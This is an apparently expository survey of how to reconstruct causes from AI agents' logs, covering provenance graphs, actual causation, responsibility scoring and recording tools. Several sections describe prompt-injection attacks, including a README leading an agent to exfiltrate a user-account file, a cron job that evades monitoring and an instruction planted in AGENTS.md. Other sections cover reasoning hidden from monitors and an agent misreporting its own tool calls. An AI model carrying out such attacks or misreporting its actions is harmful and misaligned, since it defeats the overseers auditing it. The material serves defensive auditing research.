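# Reconstructing causal structure from an AI agent's logs when its reasoning is unobserved

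## What an agent's log shows and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a web search or a payment system and receiving their results. The software around the model usually stores a log of externally visible events, such as tool calls, results, messages and file changes. Reconstructing causal structure from a log means working out which events influenced which others. For example, if an agent queried a database and then escalated a case to a human, the query result may have led to the escalation, or the agent may have been going to escalate anyway. The order of events cannot show which explanation is right, because much of the process that selects an action happens inside the model and is not logged.

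Developers need to know what caused a failure so they can debug the agent. When an agent pays a refund it should not have paid, the log lists every step, but Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step to fix is usually not the one that made the payment, because the damage was often done earlier. Incident investigators also need to know the cause. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), count incident investigation as part of oversight, alongside audits before deployment and monitoring in use. The need is practical, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions an incident during the institute's own testing. For auditors, the question is also a legal one. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) describes a gap in the timetable of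 the EU's AI Act. The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the Article 12 logging duty, which could supply the evidence for an explanation, to 2 December 2027.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives before producing its next output. The initial context contains the system's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The output often begins with a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer or action. The output ends in either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The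 software executes any tool call, adds the call and its result to the context, and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a message without calling a tool. A single run, from request to outcome, can contain hundreds of tool calls.

Codex sends the whole context with every query, and the old context is an exact prefix of the new one. An earlier step can therefore influence a later one only through the context or through the outside world, as when the agent writes a file and reads it back later. When the context passes a certain length, Codex compacts it, replacing the conversation with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted and unreadable to the user.

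### What the log keeps and drops

How much of this ends up in a log depends on the settings. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for monitoring software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* (April 2026 version) specifies what a monitoring tool should store about each model call and tool call. Every record must include the type of operation and the provider. It should also include the model's name, the token counts, the temperature (a setting for how random the output is) and the name of the tool when these are available. The instructions, messages, tool-call arguments and tool results are optional and off by default, because they are often large and may contain private data. Under the default settings, an investigator could therefore learn that an agent called a tool named "fraud check" but not which order the tool checked or what it returned.

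Even fuller logs lack some fields. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for auditing groups of agents, has each message cite the earlier messages it relies on, and records the exact model and random seed so that someone can re-run the step later. *AUDITA* lists all three as missing from standard logs. This is slightly overstated for the seed, since OpenTelemetry has a field for it, but that field is filled only if the request set a seed. The extra record is small, at 393 bytes per signed message and 118 kilobytes per complete incident.

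With several agents, the information is also scattered. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes cases where the record is incomplete or fragmented from cases where it is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify. Better records help in both cases, but not when many individually reasonable actions combined to cause the harm, because then there is no decisive step to find.

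The largest omission from an agent's log is its reasoning. Anthropic's developer interface never returns the raw chain of thought, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. On recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2, the reasoning field is empty by default, and developers who request text get a summary written by a different model. In *The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna found a 600-character signature in place of the reasoning in the session files of Anthropic's coding agent. Codex similarly records a summary next to an encrypted block.

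During a series of tool calls, the developer's software has to send the encrypted copy of the reasoning back unchanged, and Anthropic's server decrypts it and restores the original to the context. Reasoning that the model wrote before its first action can therefore influence later actions, while the developer's log holds only the encrypted copy. According to McCanna, getting the full text requires an enterprise agreement. Anthropic bills for all of the reasoning, so the token count roughly shows how much took place, but not what it contained.

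Some reasoning never becomes text. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Even a log with the full chain of thought could miss that much reasoning. "Unlogged reasoning" means reasoning that influenced the agent but is missing from the log, either because someone dropped, summarised or encrypted it or because the model never wrote it.

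### Causes, interventions and hidden variables

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in treating each arrow as a direct cause. An arrow from A to B means that changing A, with other things held fixed, can change B.

A standard example from medicine shows how causation differs from correlation. A physician sees that patients who take a drug recover more often, and *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) asks whether the drug causes recovery or age drives both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 young patients and 20 of 100 old patients take the drug, and that 90% of the young and 50% of the old recover whether or not they take it. Then 82 of the 100 patients who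 took the drug recover (72 young and 10 old), compared with 58 of the 100 who did not (18 young and 40 old). The records show a gap of 24 percentage points even though the drug has no effect. Age influences both taking the drug and recovering, so if the records omit it, age is a hidden common cause, or confounder.

Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, rather than only recording the value it happened to take. Whether we give the drug to all 200 patients or to none, 140 recover. The gap in recovery rates disappears because age no longer affects who takes the drug.

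A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. If a drug cures patients only by lowering their fever, then fever is a mediator, and the drug would have no effect if a doctor kept the patients' temperature fixed by other means.

The usual way to write all this down is as a set of structural equations, one for each variable:

X = f(parents of X, U)

The parents are the variables with arrows into X, and the noise term U is everything else that affects X. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

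Shah applies this form to agents. At step k the model receives a context s and produces an action a, so that a = f(s, u), where the noise u includes the random draw of each token. The environment returns a result, and the software adds the action and the result to the context. At the end, a scoring rule assigns the run an outcome between 0 and 1. Noise remains even when a developer sets the temperature to zero, because small rounding differences on a shared server can still change the output. An intervention on an agent might force a different action or replace a tool result, and the model then generates every later step again. Because of the noise, the same intervention can lead to different outcomes, so measuring their distribution takes repeated runs.

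Very little can be inferred from the loop itself about which causal arrows exist. Every earlier item in the context is a possible parent of every later action, so 100 tool calls leave 4,950 candidate arrows between pairs of calls. Many of those will carry no effect. Mahale works through a four-step chain in which only a retrieval and a later tool call affect the outcome. Each has the value 0 or 1, and the outcome is their average. The tool call copies the retrieval nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. In a run where the tool call copied a retrieval value of 1, the outcome was 1. Setting the retrieval to 0 with the same noise makes the tool call 0 as well, and the outcome falls to 0. If the tool call is instead held at 1, the outcome falls only to 0.5. Half of the retrieval's effect in that run therefore passes through the tool call, which is a mediator. A log would list all four steps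 in the same way, even though the other two have no path to the outcome.

### The refund agent

Consider a customer-service agent that handles refunds. It reads a ticket, may call a fraud check, and then either pays the refund or escalates the case to a human. The log contains the ticket, the call to the fraud check if there was one, the result, and the final action. It does not contain the agent's suspicion of fraud. "Suspicion" here is only a label for a variable, namely whether the model's reasoning, written or not, treats the ticket as probably fraudulent. In structural form:

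- suspicion = f(ticket, noise)
- fraud check = f(ticket, suspicion, noise)
- result = f(ticket, fraud check, noise), with the value "none" if the agent made no check
- pay or escalate = f(ticket, suspicion, result, noise)

Suppose the logs show that the agent escalates far more often after a fraud check than without one. The results of the check may lead it to escalate, or suspicion may lead it both to run the check and to escalate, whatever the results, or nearly so. The logs could look the same either way, just as the drug looked effective when age was missing from the records. Suspicion can also be a mediator between the ticket and the final action, since a strangely worded ticket may make the agent suspicious.

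### Three graphs of one run

At least three different graphs could describe the refund agent, and people use the word "causal" for all of them.

A provenance graph shows which artefacts and steps went into producing which others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, builds its graph from typed relations such as "use" and "generate", which the software around the model can emit as it runs. It labels each arrow with its edge origin, meaning how the arrow came to be recorded. It excludes order in time as a relation, since one step following another does not establish that the second depended on the first. *AgentTrace* (2026), a method for finding the root cause of failures, uses looser criteria. It links consecutive actions by the same agent, messages sent to messages received, and data produced to data consumed, and calls the result a causal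 graph. For the refund agent, this gives an arrow from the fraud check to the escalation simply because one came after the other. Such a graph may be useful for listing possible causes, but it would include this arrow even if the agent would have escalated regardless of the fraud check.

In the causal graph of the agent's behaviour, an arrow from the fraud-check result to the escalation means that a different result, with the ticket and the suspicion unchanged, could have led to a different action. The graph includes the suspicion whether or not it was logged. The log alone is not enough to establish the arrow, and the direct test is to change the result and run the agent again.

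The graph of the internal computation lies in the network's activations, which turn a context into an output. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) extracted interpretable features from the activations of GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model. They learned a graph of the dependencies among these features and then intervened on the features. Interventions that followed the graph scored 5.65 on their measure of downstream effect, against 1.03 for random ones. Other researchers test causal links inside a model with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Even for a model's internals, "graph" can mean different things. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues distinguish graphs of network components from graphs of the concepts that lead a model from a text to a prediction. They build the second kind by having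 the model label and rewrite texts.

Two models that respond identically to every ticket and every fraud-check result would have the same behavioural graph over the logged events, even if they computed their decisions quite differently. A graph of one pass through the network omits what happens between passes, so it can't show how a step changes the model's later choices. Mahale notes that a step in an agent's run can have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect because of such changes.

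Of the three, only the provenance graph comes more or less directly from the log, and it can only partly stand in for the other two. If the log is complete, the provenance graph can rule out an arrow: the refund agent cannot have responded to a fraud-check result that never entered its context and had no other way of reaching it. It is harder to establish that an arrow exists. The agent's context did contain the result when it escalated, but it also contained the rest of the ticket and perhaps an encrypted paragraph of reasoning in which the model had already chosen to escalate before the check ran.

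## Deciding what an arrow in the graph means

Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for £180. The agent reads the shop's policy, which requires a fraud check on any refund above £100 and escalation if the fraud score is above 0.7. The agent runs the check, gets a score of 0.82 and escalates, adding the note "escalated because of the fraud score". The log records all of this, but it doesn't show that the wording of the ticket had already led the model to treat the request as suspicious. Suppose also that the model escalates any request it treats as suspicious, whatever the score, and otherwise follows the policy.

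Whether the graph of this run should have an arrow from the score to the escalation depends on what an arrow means.

| Meaning of an arrow | Arrow from score to escalation? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Came before | Yes | The timestamps |
| Supplied data to | Yes | A record that the score was in the model's context |
| Justified | Yes | Comparing the score with the policy |
| Authorised | No, the arrow comes from the shop's instructions | A record of who permitted what |
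| Would have changed | No | A re-run with a low score, which still ends in escalation |
| Actually caused in this run | Only together with the suspicion | Changing the score and the suspicion, separately and together |

The rest of the graph changes too. The log has five events (ticket, policy, check, score and escalation), so a graph of time order has ten arrows, one for each pair of events. A graph of justification has only two arrows into the escalation, from the policy and the score.

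The "would have changed" row covers only this run, in which the score made no difference to the action. A causal graph of the agent in general would still include the arrow from the score, because the score changes the action when the model is not suspicious.

### Nine relations and three origins

Wang and colleagues divide these meanings more finely, into nine relations, each with its own test and a list of possible origins. An instrumented edge comes from the software around the model, an inferred edge from a person or model judging the run afterwards, and a declared edge from the agent's own account.

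| Relation | Holds when | Possible origins |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The software supplied an item to a step | Instrumented |
| Generate | A step produced an item | Instrumented |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Instrumented, inferred |
| Trigger | Something caused a later step to happen at all | Instrumented, inferred |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently if an earlier item or step had been absent or different | Inferred |
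| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | Inferred, declared |
| Support | One item's content gives good grounds for a claim or step | Inferred, declared |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | Inferred, declared |
| Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority makes an item unusable as grounds | Inferred, declared |

"Use" is much weaker than "depend-on". An agent may read ten passages and depend on only one of them, so a graph that treats every use as a dependence will contain too many causes. The arrows for both relations run from the later step back to the earlier item, so anyone who copies them into a causal graph has to reverse them.

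Either support or dependence can occur without the other. In the refund run, the score supports the escalation, but the escalation does not depend on it. Wang and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an incorrect item in an agent's memory triggers an action. The trigger edge is correct even though the item is false, and it does not imply a support edge. Annotators also need to decide in advance how strong the grounds for a support edge must be, or others will not be able to reproduce their edges.

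Depend-on has to be inferred unless ordinary code controls the step, because a log holds only one value for each variable in a run. The log of the refund run pairs a score of 0.82 with an escalation, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done at 0.10. To find out whether the action depended on the score, an investigator has to re-run the agent with the score changed or removed, inject a fault, or track how information flows through the system. When code controls the step, the software can log the edge directly. For example, if the software always retries a tool call after an error, that rule establishes that the error triggered the retry.

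An edge could be taken directly from the agent's note, which gives a cause, but Wang and colleagues count an edge taken from a stated rationale as declared, the weakest origin. The rationale is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind the action. A citation can point to a passage that played no part in the answer, and a stored memory can drive an action without appearing in the rationale. In the refund run, the agent left the suspicion out of its note and cited a score that made no difference.

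Declared edges are still worth keeping, provided that they are labeled separately from inferred ones so that the graph shows where the two differ. If an agent cites a source for a claim and an annotator finds that the source does not support it, the graph can record a citation error. If a source supports the claim but the agent did not cite it, the graph can record a gap in attribution.

### Authority and the limits of a log

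None of the nine relations covers authorisation. Wang and colleagues considered an "authorized-by" relation but left the question open because the works they surveyed express permission only indirectly. The gap matters when one agent works for several people, or for one person on several tasks. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) call each grant of authority a delegation and prove that standard logs cannot show which actions belong to which delegation.

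The example has one agent, two delegations that overlap in time, and six events. Monitoring software has given each event a trace identifier, which marks calls in the same connected chain of requests.

1. Read a Drive file (trace A)
2. Read a Slack channel (trace B)
3. Read a second Drive file (trace A)
4. Read a Confluence page (trace B)
5. Post to Slack (trace B)
6. Write a Drive file (trace A)

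One possible assignment follows the traces. Events 1, 3 and 6 belong to the first delegation, perhaps "update the sales file", and events 2, 4 and 5 belong to the second, perhaps "answer a question on Slack". Mishra and Sharad's second assignment groups the events by tool and gives the Drive events to the first delegation. As printed, the example doesn't work, because the Drive events are exactly the events in trace A, so the two assignments are identical.

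In a different split, events 1, 2 and 3 could belong to "gather the sales figures" and events 4, 5 and 6 to "publish a summary". Every field in the log would be the same. But if event 6 overwrote the wrong file, the error would fall under the second delegation in this split and under the first in the earlier one. If each delegation covers at least one event, 62 assignments (2⁶ − 2) fit this log.

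The general proof is short. Treat logging as a function that takes in everything about a run, including the true assignment, and returns the events, their causal links and their attributes:

F(events, links, attributes, delegations, assignment) = (events, links, attributes)

The assignment isn't recorded in the log, so any two assignments give the same log and nobody can infer the right one from it. This holds for any log with at least two events and no field that encodes the delegation.

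The proof depends mostly on that last condition, so it is best read as an argument for adding a field. It does not rule out a good guess from timing or content, or apply to a system that stamps each action with a delegation identifier as it runs. Mishra and Sharad built such a system, which increased the size of a record from 341 to 588 bytes. In their simulation of an agent reading from several tools in parallel, grouping events by trace recovered a median of only 6% of a delegation's events. It recovered all of them in another workflow, where each delegation happened to produce a single connected trace. Grouping by the identifier recovers, by construction, every event that passes through the system.

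The proof does not show that the user intended an action. If malicious text in a document leads the agent to share a file, Mishra and Sharad still assign that action to the delegation under which it ran, even if the user did not want it. An authority arrow also does not show which actions influenced which, since one delegation can cover actions that had no effect on each other, and a causal chain can cross several delegations.

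### What caused the outcome in this run

Investigators usually want to know what caused one event, such as a particular customer's refund. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls this actual causality, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". Under the simplest test, which lawyers call "but for", A caused B if B would not have happened without A.

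This test fails when there is a backup. Suppose two agents order the same refund, and the payment system pays the first order and rejects the second as a duplicate. Without the first order, the second would have gone through and the customer would still have been paid. By the but-for test, the first order did not cause the payment, which is clearly wrong. (Halpern's version has two children throwing rocks at a bottle, one slightly ahead of the other.)

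Halpern's modified test has three conditions. A set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, W, such that if we hold W at the values it actually took and change X, the outcome does not happen.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the duplicate case, the second order did not pay out. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the first order, there is no payment, so the first order is a cause. The second order is not a cause, because if we remove it, the first order still pays out, whatever else we hold at its actual value.

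Earlier versions of the definition let an investigator set W to values it never took. The modified definition allows only actual values, which affects cases where two things were each sufficient for the outcome. In Halpern's example, lightning and a dropped match start a forest fire that either would have started alone. Each is a cause under the earlier versions, but under the modified one the cause is the pair, and each is only part of it. The refund run has the same structure, because neither lowering the score nor removing the suspicion prevents the escalation alone, but doing both does.

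The answer also depends on which variables are in the model. Suppose the refund model had separate variables for "escalated on suspicion alone", "escalated on the score alone" and "escalated on both". We could then hold the first two at false and lower the score. "Escalated on both" would become false, so there would be no escalation, and the score would count as a cause by itself. Halpern considers this desirable, because including a mechanism in the model suggests that we care about it. An investigator's causal verdict is therefore incomplete without the list of variables.

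#### Degrees of responsibility

A yes-or-no verdict treats a decisive act and a redundant one alike. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. A factor that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. In the refund run, the escalation depends on the score after one change, removing the suspicion, so the score's responsibility is 1/2. The suspicion's responsibility is also 1/2.

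The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6 and the six voters' to 6, so the degrees are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* also warns that the degree does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1.

An omission can be a cause in the same way as an act. *AUDITA* includes a case in which a robot is moving under a standing command, a sensor detects a person, and a supervising agent fails to send the halt that its duties require. The harm needs both the command and the missing halt:

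harm = command AND no halt

Preventing either one prevents the harm, so each has a responsibility of 1, but only the supervisor broke a rule. To represent the omission, the model needs a variable for the message that nobody sent. *AUDITA* creates such a variable only where a registered duty required the message, which excludes all the other things that nobody did.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, and they distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what an agent knew. They also assume that the structural equations are known. That is a large assumption for the refund agent, because the calculation above used a suspicion that is not in the log.

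### How AUDITA applies the test

*AUDITA* uses this theory to assign responsibility among several agents. It first discards any command that has no recorded path to the harm, or whose intended effect never happened. It then applies the modified test to the remaining commands and grades them. Finally, it re-runs the incident without each proposed cause and reports only those whose removal makes the harm less likely. It also checks whether each agent broke one of its registered duties, and finds an agent culpable only if it broke a duty and was also a cause of the harm.

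The guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- **Replayable components.** Every part of the system can be re-run exactly. With a model on a company's shared servers this fails, and the result becomes a statistical estimate.
- **A recorded channel.** Agents influence each other only through messages in the record.
- **Secure keys.** Nobody has stolen the keys with which agents sign their messages, although the agents themselves may be malicious.

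The guarantees also depend on complete citations, because the path from a command to the harm runs through them. These citations are declared edges in Wang and colleagues' terms. A signature proves who declared an edge, but not that every edge was declared. The software rejects a command that cites nothing, but a language model could still omit one of several messages that influenced it. The omitted message would then have no path to the harm, and its author could be cleared before any re-run.

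The main experiment used a group of agents solving school mathematics problems: a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier, mostly running on Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model. Each method's error was the total difference between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the true ones. A language model that read the log and named a culprit had an error of 0.589. Removing one step at a time gave an error of 0.408, and Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over many combinations of agents, gave 0.223. *AUDITA* had an error of 0.170, or 0.159 in a version that never saw the correct answers.

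*AUDITA* implements the same theory of responsibility and duty that produced the "true" degrees, so the comparison favours it. Without the duty check, its error rose to 0.408, no better than removing one step at a time, so most of the gain on these problems came from knowing the agents' duties. On the smallest model tested, Shapley values had a lower error than *AUDITA* (0.041 against 0.111).

*AUDITA* made no errors on simulated robot accidents with known causes. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it assigned no blame, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even when the prompt offered "none" as an answer. But on 184 stored logs that nobody could re-run, it identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the judges.

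Another experiment deliberately broke the second assumption by moving 31% of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel. This hid responsibility amounting to 0.157, but in 1,200 trials *AUDITA* never assigned too much responsibility to anyone. The same may not hold for methods that only read logs, because *AUDITA* re-runs an incident without a command, which removes the false links that a hidden common cause can create.

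An agent can also cause harm without being at fault. In 600 simulated incidents, a malicious agent made the harm depend on an innocent agent's message, for example by issuing a dangerous command only if that message arrived. The innocent agent's responsibility rose to 1 every time, correctly, because the harm would not have happened without its message. But the innocent agent had broken no duty, so *AUDITA* never found it culpable.

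### Which meaning suits which question

- **Could this event have influenced that one?** Order in time rules out causes that came too late. Supply arrows narrow the list further, if the log is complete.
- **Did the agent have good grounds for the action?** Use justification, with a threshold fixed in advance.
- **On whose authority did the agent act?** Use authorisation, which needs an identifier recorded when the action ran.
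- **What would a developer have to change to get a different result?** Use "would have changed", tested by re-running the agent. The answer depends on whether later steps may change too (the total effect) or stay as they were (the direct effect).
- **What brought about this particular outcome?** Use actual causation, especially where there were backups, several sufficient causes or omissions. State the variables in the model, and the duties if the question is also one of fault.

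## Capturing actions and tracing dependencies within one run

A missing supply arrow rules out a cause only if the log would have recorded the supply had it happened. What the log records depends on whether the recording software runs inside the agent's program, at the connection between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system underneath both.

### Recording inside the agent's program

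Developers often record events in the agent framework, the library that runs the agent's loop. Each time the framework calls the model or a tool, it emits an event in a format such as OpenTelemetry's. These events are easy to interpret because the framework has both the model's response and the resulting tool call. But if the agent runs a shell command that starts a script, and the script downloads a file and opens a network connection, the framework records only one tool call.

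Turning events into a graph requires choosing what the nodes and arrows represent. A common choice is PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard with three kinds of node. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is the person or software responsible for an activity, whether or not AI is involved. When the refund agent checks for fraud, the check is an activity that used one entity (the order number) and generated another (the score of 0.82).

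*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds categories for prompts and models, which PROV lacks. A model call becomes an activity that uses a prompt and a model and generates a response. A tool run becomes an activity informed by one or more model calls. A developer adds one line of code above each tool's definition and wraps the model. The software then records their inputs and outputs on every call, so the edges are instrumented.

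Their example is a workflow under development for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of the part, a physics model predicts the results of several settings, a scoring routine grades them, and an agent using GPT-4o picks one. If layer 900 comes out badly, an investigator can trace it back to the prompt, scores and sensor readings behind its settings. But each decision feeds into the next, so the same search also returns the decisions for all 899 earlier layers. The graph shows that each decision was available to the next one, but not whether it affected the next one.

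The underlying system, Flowcept, can also capture data without changes to the code. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) explains that it can monitor databases, message queues and file systems from outside, although instrumented code gives finer detail about each task. The records have a "used" field and a "generated" field. In one record from a chemistry workflow, "used" includes two fragments of a molecule, and "generated" includes the energy needed to break the bond between them.

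### Recording from the operating system

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records an agent's activity from outside its program, so the agent's code does not have to change. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some of these programs attach to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic and capture the text sent to and received from the model. Others capture system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. This method can't recover a chain of thought that the provider encrypted or withheld, because the agent's machine never has the key.

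The software then has to match model responses to system calls. AgentSight uses three clues: whether the calling process descends from the agent's process, whether the call came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response, and whether its arguments, such as a filename, appear in the response. In one test, a README file directed a coding agent to a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the machine's user-account file to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and merged 521 events into 37. It slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%.

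#### A job that runs after the agent has exited

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that this kind of matching misses. An attacker asks an agent to write a script and schedule it with cron, the Linux service that runs jobs at set times. The agent does so and exits. An hour later, cron starts a shell that runs the script and connects to the attacker's machine.

The shell descends from cron rather than from the agent, so AgentSight does not capture it. Capturing every process would not be enough, because an hour is thousands of times longer than the matching window. A matching script name would also be weak evidence, since different files can have the same name.

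AgentLoupe attaches a label to the files themselves. Suppose the agent's prompt gets label 17:

1. The agent writes the script and the cron entry, and the kernel stores label 17 against both files.
2. The agent exits, but the files keep their labels.
3. Cron opens its schedule an hour later and takes on label 17.
4. Cron starts a shell, which inherits the label from cron and also receives it from the script.
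5. The shell opens a connection, and the log records that event with label 17.

An investigator who starts from the suspicious connection can now look up label 17 and find the prompt.

| Recording method | What it captures of the attack | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The prompt and the call that scheduled the job | The job, the shell and the connection |
| Ordinary system monitoring | The files, the job, the shell and the connection | The prompt that led the agent to write the files |
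| AgentSight | The prompt and the agent's own file changes | Everything cron did later |
| AgentLoupe | The path from the prompt to the connection | No step in this case |

The same method connected two sessions of a coding agent. In the first, the agent wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance. In the second, an agent given an ordinary user request opened the file and ran the command in it.

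AgentLoupe slowed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by 4.5% on reading a repository, 8.0% on writing code and 7.7% on compiling. AgentSight slowed it by 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on the same tasks. With label-passing turned off, AgentLoupe's slowdown fell to 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1%, so label-passing accounts for most of it. The negative figure suggests that differences of a few tenths of a percent are noise.

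Bao and colleagues tested only these two cases and state that they have not measured the rates of false and missed links. The cron example suggests how false links could arise. Cron keeps running after it takes on label 17, and a new process inherits its parent's label. Taken literally, the rules would also give label 17 to the next unrelated job cron starts, unless an expiry time or a filter stopped it.

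### Checking an agent's own account

An agent can also keep its own record. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose an Agent Execution Record in which the agent writes down what it meant to do at each step, which tool it called, what it observed and what it inferred. Since an agent can misreport any of this, they compare its tool calls with three other logs, which it can read but not change:

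- **Tool connection.** A wrapper around each tool server logs every request and response.
- **Shell.** A hook logs each command before it runs.
- **Files.** A background process logs every file that appears, changes or disappears.

After the run, a program called the reconciler looks for calls that the agent invented, left out, or reported with the wrong tool name or inputs. It combines the results into a fidelity score between 0 and 1. In Vispute and Kadam's deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its actual request named Ashburn. The reconciler can catch this error without any information about why the agent made it.

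A perfect match would confirm the actions but not the reasoning. Vispute and Kadam's main example, an agent investigating a database failure, shows this, apparently by accident. The agent looks up the database's network name, gets three addresses and writes that all three are "responding". Its final report then cites this step to rule out a network fault, giving the reason "All nodes reachable". A name lookup doesn't contact the machines at those addresses, so it can't show that they are reachable. The reconciler would find the right tool and input, even though the declared edge from the lookup to the conclusion is wrong.

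The reconciler also can't distinguish between two runs in which the agent makes the same calls for different reasons. For example, an agent might check a database's listener (the program that accepts connections) because it is working through a list, or because it noticed a code in an error message. Vispute and Kadam have only planned their evaluation, so there are no figures for how many errors the reconciler catches.

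#### Coverage and fidelity

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, separate two ways in which a record can fall short. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Record fidelity is the share of the necessary fields that survive, averaged over the actions that do appear:

coverage = recorded actions / all relevant actions

fidelity = average of (necessary fields recorded / necessary fields)

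In their example, a log shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct what happened.

Suppose an agent takes five relevant actions, and an auditor needs four fields for each: the tool, the arguments, the result and the time. One log records only the tool and the time for all five actions, so its coverage is 1 and its fidelity is 0.5. Another log records all four fields for three actions but omits the other two, which ran inside a script, so its coverage is 0.6 and its fidelity is 1.

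The first log shows the order of all five actions but not what data passed between them. With the second, an investigator can draw accurate arrows between three actions in a graph, but may wrongly conclude that two of them are unconnected because the link ran through a missing action. This error is harder to notice than the missing data flow, since a log contains no sign of the actions it missed. Measuring coverage therefore requires an independent record, such as Vispute and Kadam's three logs.

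Even a log that scores 1 on both measures would not show which steps influenced which, because, as Nian and colleagues note, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on.

### Dependency explosion

Recording more events also adds more possible causes. Security researchers met this problem long before AI agents, when tracing attacks through operating-system logs. Such a log shows that a program read some data and later wrote a file, but not which data went into the file. To be sure of missing nothing, an investigator has to link every output to every earlier input, which leads to a problem called dependency explosion. If a program reads 200 inputs and writes one output after each, there are 20,100 links, even if each output depends on only one input.

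Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, give the example of a user who visits 11 websites and reads 14 emails over 29 minutes. The user follows a link in one email to a malicious page and downloads a program that lets an attacker in. The log shows that the browser created the malicious file, but it also shows 225 network connections from the browser, any of which could have been the file's source.

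Timing does not help much. The browser queues file writes, so there is a delay between viewing a page and saving a file. During that delay, the browser used 21 harmless connections, and the one closest in time to the file's creation was to Google.

Lee and colleagues' solution, BEEP, divides a program's execution into smaller units. A program that runs for a long time usually has a main loop that waits for an event, handles it and waits again. All 94 programs they examined worked this way. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit and links an output only to the inputs of the same unit. It links two units only if one left data in memory that the other picked up, as happens with the queue of file-writing tasks. In the browser case, this produced a much smaller graph:

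| Method | Processes | Files | Network channels | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Linux log | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 |
| Splitting at each network read | 50 | 14 | 39 | 145 |
| BEEP | 10 | 2 | 6 | 23 |

BEEP's graph still contained the path from the email to the malicious program. Splitting at each network read lost that path, so a smaller graph is not always more accurate. Across three simulated attacks, BEEP's graphs were on average 40.93 times smaller than those from the standard log. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and made the logs about 12% larger.

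Partitioning can create too many units or miss the connections between them. *MPI* reports that five minutes of browsing in 11 tabs gave a BEEP graph with thousands of nodes, because every scroll and mouse movement became a unit. BEEP also relies on training runs to learn which memory operations connect units. Ma, Zhai and colleagues had not used the browser's Back button in training, so the causal chain broke at a page where the user had gone back. In their alternative, a developer marks the data structures that represent a task, such as a browser tab, and the software divides the execution by task. Most programs they tested needed only two or three marks for each way of dividing them.

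The same problem arises between machines if an investigator joins two machines' graphs whenever one connects to the other. *HADES* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) divides the activity by logon session instead.

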